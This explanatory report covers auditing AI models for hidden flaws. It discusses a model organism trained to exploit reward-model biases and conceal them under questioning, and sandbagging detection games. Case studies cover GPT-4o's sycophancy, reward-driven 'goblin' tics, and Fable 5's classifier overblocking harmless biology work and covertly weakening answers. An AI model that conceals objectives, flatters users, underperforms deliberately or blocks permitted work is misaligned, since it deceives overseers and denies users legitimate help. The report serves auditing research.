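Access to the training data probably mattered most. Team 3 had the weights but never used them, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the data. But Team 4's researchers also came from outside Anthropic and had less time for the second part of the audit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data access.

### The public copy resists questioning

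Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and released the resulting model and its data. A *model organism* is a model that researchers have given a flaw to study it. They used the same invented documents but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. This model also exploited five biases that were absent from its preference pairs.

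They tried several standard audits but didn't run a blind game. Claude held 100 conversations with the model at each stage of training, adapting its questions to the answers. Claude easily got the model to talk about reward model biases before the concealment training but almost never succeeded afterwards, even when Claude knew the secret in advance.

Two tricks that had worked on the original model also failed on the copy. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own had exposed the biases in 1.2% of attempts on the original, and having it complete a sentence about "the assistant" outside a conversation had exposed them in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero on the copy.

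Sheshadri and colleagues had more success with a ready-made sparse autoencoder that had never seen the invented documents. One of its 20 most active features responded when the model exploited a bias, such as by adding a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. The feature also responded to the documents about the Oxford study. But in the original Llama it responded mostly to scientific and technical text. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a blind team.

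Some of the model's denials may not come from concealment. *"Did you lie?" (2026)* asked this model and ordinary Llama 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives, and found that neither reported reliably on itself. The model could describe the biases before its concealment training, but it had been trained on documents describing them, and most real flaws have no such description for a model to repeat.

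### Comparing the model with its original

An auditor who also has the model from before its special training can look for what changed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, did this without asking either model any questions. At each point in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a number, called a logit, that determines how likely the token is to come next. For a token v after the text x, they calculate

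Δ(v, x) = logit in the trained model − logit in the original model

They recommend doing this at the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position, the program records the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists.

On the public copy of the auditing game model, the ranking contained tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases, although the web texts had nothing to do with them. Variants of "AI", the subject that all the biases have in common, took the first four places. "Kotlin" came fifth and "chocolate" eighth, and "decimal" and the names of several chemical elements were also near the top. With Spanish or multilingual texts, the ranking included words for colours, which match an invented preference for colour words in Spanish answers, one of the biases left out of the reward training.

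This would give a blind team a useful start, but less than the figure of one third suggests, because Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had. An auditor without the list would see that training had involved chocolate and Kotlin, a programming language, but not that the model adds chocolate to recipes or avoids a particular feature of Kotlin. The token "AI" also doesn't point specifically to reward models. The method also needs the original model and its logits, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

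### What a policy reveals about its scorer

All these audits examined a policy whose behaviour reflected what it had learned about scorers, rather than a scorer itself. A reward model doesn't conceal information or answer questions about its motives, so the results on concealment and interrogation don't apply to it.

A trained policy can reveal what its scorer rewards. If a chatbot starts putting chocolate in omelettes after reinforcement learning, the reward model is a likely cause. An auditor could train a small policy against a reward model, then use Diff Mining to compare it with the version from before training. This might expose a bias that nobody had thought to test for, much as a training run revealed that a judge accepted "Thought Process:" as an answer.

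The program that scored Haiku gave no reward for five of the biases, but the model showed them anyway. An auditor who inferred the scorer's biases from the model's behaviour would have wrongly attributed these five to the scorer. The auditor should therefore test each suspected bias on the scorer itself, for example by adding chocolate to a recipe and checking whether the score rises. The model's behaviour may also fail to reveal a bias towards something the model never writes during training.

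### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

The main objection to the auditing game is that documents explained the planted flaw. Real biases usually emerge from many small patterns in the data, with no document describing them. A commenter on Anthropic's post *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* suggested that much of the success might disappear if a model learned its flaw during reinforcement learning instead. One of the researchers agreed that the explicit documents were plausibly quite important for all the auditing techniques.

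Marks and colleagues also list accidents that made the game easier. The invented documents sat next to each other in the data, so finding one led to several more. The documents also reused fictional names, and one of Team 3's two routes to them began with such a name. The training data mistakenly included some private notes, which helped Team 2. Marks and colleagues say that none of the teams depended on the names or the notes. This is plausible for Team 3, which was about to search for "reward model" anyway.

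In other ways the planted flaw was harder to find than a natural one. Few real chatbots have been trained specifically to hide a flaw. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which uses the public copy to test another auditing method, points out that the biases are fictional, so a reviewer can't recognise them from the model's answers alone. An auditor would recognise excessive flattery as a sign of a familiar flaw, but would have no reason to suspect one from an atomic number in brackets.

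The difficulty of detection also depends on which flaw the researchers plant. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in language models. When the models gave a biased answer, their written reasoning used the bias 79% of the time for race, 44% for gender and 9% for age. An automated auditor that could only question the models had scores that closely followed the same order. The detection rate for one planted bias may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for another.

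Another weakness is that every team in the auditing game knew something was wrong with the model. An auditor who reports a flaw in every system would flag every flawed one, so a fair test also needs systems without planted flaws. Kocher and colleagues mention a game with two models that deliberately underperformed and three that didn't. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

A more realistic test for reward models could avoid several of these problems. One team would flip the labels on some preference pairs, as Shi and colleagues did, train a reward model on them, and give it to auditors along with a model trained on the original labels. The auditors wouldn't know which model had the flaw. The flaw would come from the data, as natural flaws do, and no document would explain it. Even a perfect record on such tests wouldn't mean that auditors could detect the cryptographic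 backdoors that querying cannot reveal.

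## Failures found after deployment

Products in everyday use also have flaws that no researcher planted. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show how such flaws are found. In the first two, rewards that OpenAI used in training gave ChatGPT habits that the company didn't want. In the third, Anthropic's classifier for Claude Fable 5 blocked harmless questions about biology, as the company had expected it to. Most of the evidence comes from the two companies, and outsiders can't check much of it without access to their training data and traffic.

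### ChatGPT starts to flatter its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

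The checks before launch had been mostly favourable. The model generally did well on OpenAI's test sets, which cover subjects such as maths, coding and personality. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. The only warning came from the experts who chat with each new model before launch. Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly named flattery.

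No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI went ahead with the launch because the numbers were good, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the flattery. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The company's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback.

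A made-up example shows how a second reward can reverse what a model learns. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the user-feedback reward scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. The policy trains on a weighted average of the two:

| Weight on main reward | Weight on user feedback | Frank answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +1.0 |
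| 80% | 20% | +0.4 |
| 60% | 40% | −0.2 |

The policy still learns to be frank when user feedback has 20% of the weight, but it learns to flatter when the weight rises to 40%, even though neither reward has changed. An auditor who tested each reward separately would learn that one of them favours flattery, but would have to score answers with the weighted total to find out whether the total favours it too.

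Similar arithmetic explains how three changes can each look harmless. If each one takes 0.4 points off the frank answer's 1-point lead, any two leave it 0.2 points ahead, but all three put it 0.2 points behind.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new reward. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a flattering model does well in both training and the test. People also click before they know how good the advice was. Someone who quits a job because a chatbot praised the idea may have clicked thumbs-up weeks before regretting it.

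OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that confirms it. One way to test it would be to repeat the update without the new reward and see whether the flattery disappears.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when metrics are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some versions early. These measures all check the finished chatbot. A bias probe on the weighted rewards could have given a warning before training began, but the auditor would have had to judge the results by OpenAI's written rules instead of users' preferences.

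### Goblins in the answers

The second flaw was much less harmful, but OpenAI traced it further. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. The company began to check for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in the model's metaphors asked colleagues to include those words in the check.

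ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. Even after the increase, "goblin" was still rare, and OpenAI was not alarmed. No test score had dropped and no training measurement had jumped, so nothing pointed to a particular change in the model.

The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of the options was called Nerdy. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT's output:

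(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The word "goblin" was concentrated in the Nerdy personality's responses. It should have been spread more evenly if the model had merely picked up a fashion from the internet. But the concentration didn't show that a reward was at fault, because the personality's instructions told the model to use language playfully and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Those instructions might have led it to mention goblins a few times even if training hadn't encouraged the word.

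### Comparing scores with and without the word

OpenAI therefore examined the rewards themselves. The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the responses with those words higher.

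The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how many points mentioning a goblin added or how many individual responses benefited. If the words made no difference, the figure should be about 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. Chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 about 1.3% of the time.

The researchers also compared several rewards, which made it more likely that one would look biased by chance. With 20 rewards and 21 datasets, at least one reward would look this biased by chance about 24% of the time, assuming independence. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though, because the reward that stood out belonged to the same personality that produced most of the goblins.

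Like a bias probe, the audit compared responses to the same task, so the free constant for each prompt cancelled. But nobody had edited the responses, so those with goblins may also have been funnier or more playful in general, which the reward was supposed to encourage. An auditor could test the effect of the goblin alone by changing "a little goblin in your code" to "a little fault in your code" and scoring the response again.

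If the reward favoured creature words, a developer could correct it by penalising them, but if it favoured whimsical metaphors of every kind, the policy would soon produce other whimsical metaphors instead. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These additional tics fit either explanation.

Some newer audit methods might have found the habit earlier. Diff Mining lists the tokens that a model is more likely to write than its predecessor was, so it could have listed "goblin" even if no one had thought to look for it. A search that begins by reading a handful of answers would probably have missed a word this rare.

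### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without them. To find out why, OpenAI tracked mentions in both settings during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the Nerdy instructions tripled from 1% to 3%, the rate without them might triple from 0.01% to 0.03%. Both settings use the same model weights, so training in one can also change the model's behavior in the other.

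The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers often save a model's responses and use them for supervised fine-tuning, in which another model, or a later version of the same one, learns to imitate them. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring responses contain a goblin.
3. The model learns to write more of them.
4. Some of its responses become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
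5. The model that imitates those examples writes goblins even more readily.

Suppose 2% of a model's playful responses mention a goblin, but the reward scores these responses higher, so they make up 4% of those the developers save. A model trained to imitate the saved responses starts at about 4%, and another round of selection could raise this to 8%. The effect may outlast the original reward, because the saved examples already mention goblins more often. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that contained the two words.

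The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, but the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the idea that the habit spread through reused data. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have contributed directly.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell. The drop shows only that fewer people were using the personality that produced most of them. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. Neither step could change GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex that discourages mentioning goblins. It also published a command that removes the instruction, which lets outsiders see how the model behaves without it.

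An auditor who finds a biased reward should also ask which models trained on it and where those models' responses went, because correcting the reward won't correct the models or data it has already influenced.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

In the third case, Anthropic knew about the problem before launch. When it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the model's classifiers sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic warned that the classifiers would stop some harmless requests. In its early data, fewer than 5% of sessions had a switch of any kind, including switches caused by the classifiers for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model.

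Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it was expanding the block because well-resourced attackers might try to use its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein models, although nobody had explicitly trained them for this task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

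Good and bad purposes are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed from the snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. A drug company or a poisoner could ask for help isolating such a toxin, and a skilled attacker would try to sound like the drug company.

The last reason was that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Anthropic's release of the model to everyone by weeks or months. With a broad classifier, people who wanted help with code or contracts could use the model at once, while biologists got answers from the weaker model.

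The argument depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If p is the probability that a request is dangerous, blocking it is worthwhile when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

If missing a dangerous request is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. Anthropic publishes no such ratio, but it describes blocking a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless. A classifier that can distinguish a question about flu symptoms from one about altering the flu virus lets the developer shrink that margin without accepting more risk.

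### A visible safeguard and a hidden one

The biology classifier's switches came with a notice, but Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard for requests about building frontier AI systems, such as the infrastructure for training large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported for Fortune that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without telling the user.

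Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its safety testing, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected within hours of the launch. By the next day, the company had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

Hidden safeguards make audits harder because users cannot report false alarms they don't know about. A biologist who sees a notice can report a mistake, but a programmer who receives a weakened answer without one may conclude that the model is bad at the task, or may not notice anything. If the safeguard affected 0.03% of requests, 300 in every million would get weaker answers, and nobody outside the company could count how many had been flagged by mistake.

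### What users reported

*Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) describes one of the biology complaints. Patro, a genomics researcher, maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA data. Patro wanted to rewrite salmon in another programming language, and earlier Claude models had helped with similar rewrites of the lab's software. On the day Fable 5 came out, Patro sent it a long plan with instructions for writing and testing the code. The system immediately flagged the plan and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8.

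Translating a program from one language to another is harmless, but the flag may still have followed Anthropic's rules, which at launch covered most requests related to biology. Patro doesn't say which part of the plan triggered the flag. An auditor could investigate by submitting the original plan and a version that replaces the biological terms with neutral ones but keeps the programming work the same.

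Users had only a few days to find problems with Fable 5 before it became unavailable on June 12, after the US government placed export controls on it. It returned around the start of July, and more complaints followed. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that harmless requests had tripped the classifier, that some sessions had stopped mid-task, and that the overblocking had become a running joke.

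These reports helped to show which harmless requests people cared about, but Anthropic could tell without them that its own broad rules were the cause. Over several weeks, it rewrote the rules to describe permitted uses in detail and asked internal and outside experts to comment. Retraining the classifier on the new rules cut biology-related switches by about 85%, Anthropic reported from its tests in August. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork should now usually reach Fable 5, while requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

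### Why the 85% is not an error rate

The 85% is the drop in the total number of flags, correct and incorrect, so it is neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate.

Suppose users send 10,000 requests about biology. Of these, 9,000 are harmless and the rules cover the other 1,000. The original classifier flags all 10,000 and the retrained one flags 1,500, which is a fall of 85%. These are three of the possible results:

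| Harmless requests still flagged | Covered requests still flagged | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 5.6% | 0% |
| 800 | 700 | 8.9% | 30% |
| 1,100 | 400 | 12.2% | 60% |

The retraining is a great success in the first row, but in the last row the classifier lets through most of what it is supposed to stop. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate. To rule out the worse rows, the company would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same set of forbidden requests and publish the results. It would then have to use red-team attacks to test whether the new classifier is easier to get around.

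In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the improvement differently, stating that the new safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This figure is closer to a false-alarm rate because it counts only harmless requests, but it is still a relative change. The classifier would now flag 15% of such requests if it originally flagged all of them, or 6% if it originally flagged 40%.

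The August and September figures are also hard to reconcile. In the example above, an 85% fall in false alarms would reduce them from 9,000 to 1,350. If the classifier still flagged all 1,000 covered requests, total flags would fall from 10,000 to 2,350, or by 76.5%. Both figures can be right only if covered requests made up very little of the flagged traffic or flags on them also fell sharply. Anthropic may have described one measurement in two ways.

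### Changes up to the end of 2026

The biology rules have changed little since August. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which came out in September, says the model kept Fable 5's biology safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

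The company set up the Life Sciences Verification Program instead of loosening the classifier for everyone. The program gives approved scientists access to Mythos 5.1, the same model with less restrictive safeguards. This addresses ambiguous requests by adding evidence about who is asking, which a classifier can't get from the text alone.

The cybersecurity classifier changed more, and Anthropic again reported the change in two ways. It wrote that the new version blocks 60% fewer false positives and that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a new rule that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Flags on such requests were correct under the old rules and disappeared because the policy changed, so their disappearance doesn't show whether the classifier became more accurate.

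By November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it had expanded the verification programs for biology and cybersecurity. But it kept strong safeguards on the model in both areas, and it still tells users on the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that many queries in these areas go to less capable models.

### Searching real conversations for failures

Companies can look for failures without waiting for complaints by examining users' conversations with their products. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with LLM judges. The judges search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for those in which the user's mood gets worse. They then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and group similar problems.

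In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether it should remove cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed the rows, and the user lost all the data. A judge that saw only the first answer might have thought the code was fine, but the user's reaction revealed the mistake. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer of further help for eight turns in a row. Each offer was harmless, but the repetition annoyed the user, who asked it to stop.

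Conversations in which the mood deteriorated were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. They are a good place to look for violations, but most violations may be in other conversations. For example, if 5% of conversations deteriorate and those are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they make up only about 10% of the conversations with violations (0.05 × 2 / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95) = 9.5%).

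Sheahan checked the judges by comparing their findings about three versions of ChatGPT with what people already knew. The judges rated GPT-5 as less warm than GPT-4o but less prone to untrue statements, which matched public criticism and OpenAI's release notes. On a test set with severity labels from human experts, GPT-5 was a better judge than the older models o3 and o1. Like other LLM judges, these can still share blind spots with the chatbot they examine.

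The method would have had mixed success with the three cases. It might have caught some of the GPT-4o conversations, because the model sometimes made users angrier or more distressed. It would have missed the users who enjoyed the flattery, and probably the goblins, which many people found charming. It should work well for a classifier's false alarms, since people tend to get frustrated when a system blocks them. It should work less well when the classifier fails to block forbidden instructions, because the person who gets them has no reason to be upset.

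Privacy limits what a company can search. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and reduce false alarms. Business customers objected to such retention, and in September the company announced a system that stores the data on the customer's cloud infrastructure. By default, customers will do any human review themselves. This protects their privacy, but Anthropic's auditors will see fewer of the conversations in which its classifiers make mistakes.

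### Flaws that no user notices

All three flaws were easy to see in a single answer, unlike many of the flaws that auditors have found in scorers. If a reward model favours invented quotations from officials, the chatbot trained on it may produce convincing ones, and a reader who believes a quotation won't report it. Sheahan's judges found some problems that users apparently couldn't perceive.

Unequal treatment of users is even harder to notice. If a chatbot gives fuller medical answers to people who say they are nurses than to people who say they are students, each person sees only one answer. Both answers may seem reasonable, so the bias appears only when someone compares them. The increased use of "goblin" was a milder example, since a user who saw the word had no way of knowing that it had become 2.75 times as common.

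Complaints about safety classifiers are also one-sided, because people whose harmless requests are blocked complain publicly, as Patro did, while people who get past the classifier keep quiet. A company that adjusted its threshold based on complaints would keep loosening it, because it would hear about almost every kind of false alarm and hardly any misses.

### Why reports do not give a rate

The number of complaints depends on how often a system fails and how often people report it. A company that receives 500 reports may have had 1,000 failures if half the affected users reported them, or 50,000 if 1% did. The reporting rate can also change while the system stays the same. Once a failure such as goblins or blocked biology questions becomes a joke online, people start looking for examples and posting them.

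Companies also choose which cases to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about problems that the public had already noticed and the companies could at least partly explain. Companies may have found other flaws whose causes they never identified, or fixed some without announcing them. Three published cases therefore can't show how often scorers cause failures or which causes are most common.

OpenAI could measure the rise in uses of the word "goblin" because a program can count a word in every response. Flattery has no such marker, so people or a well-tested LLM judge would have to estimate how common it is by labeling a random sample of conversations, including those in which the user seemed happy.
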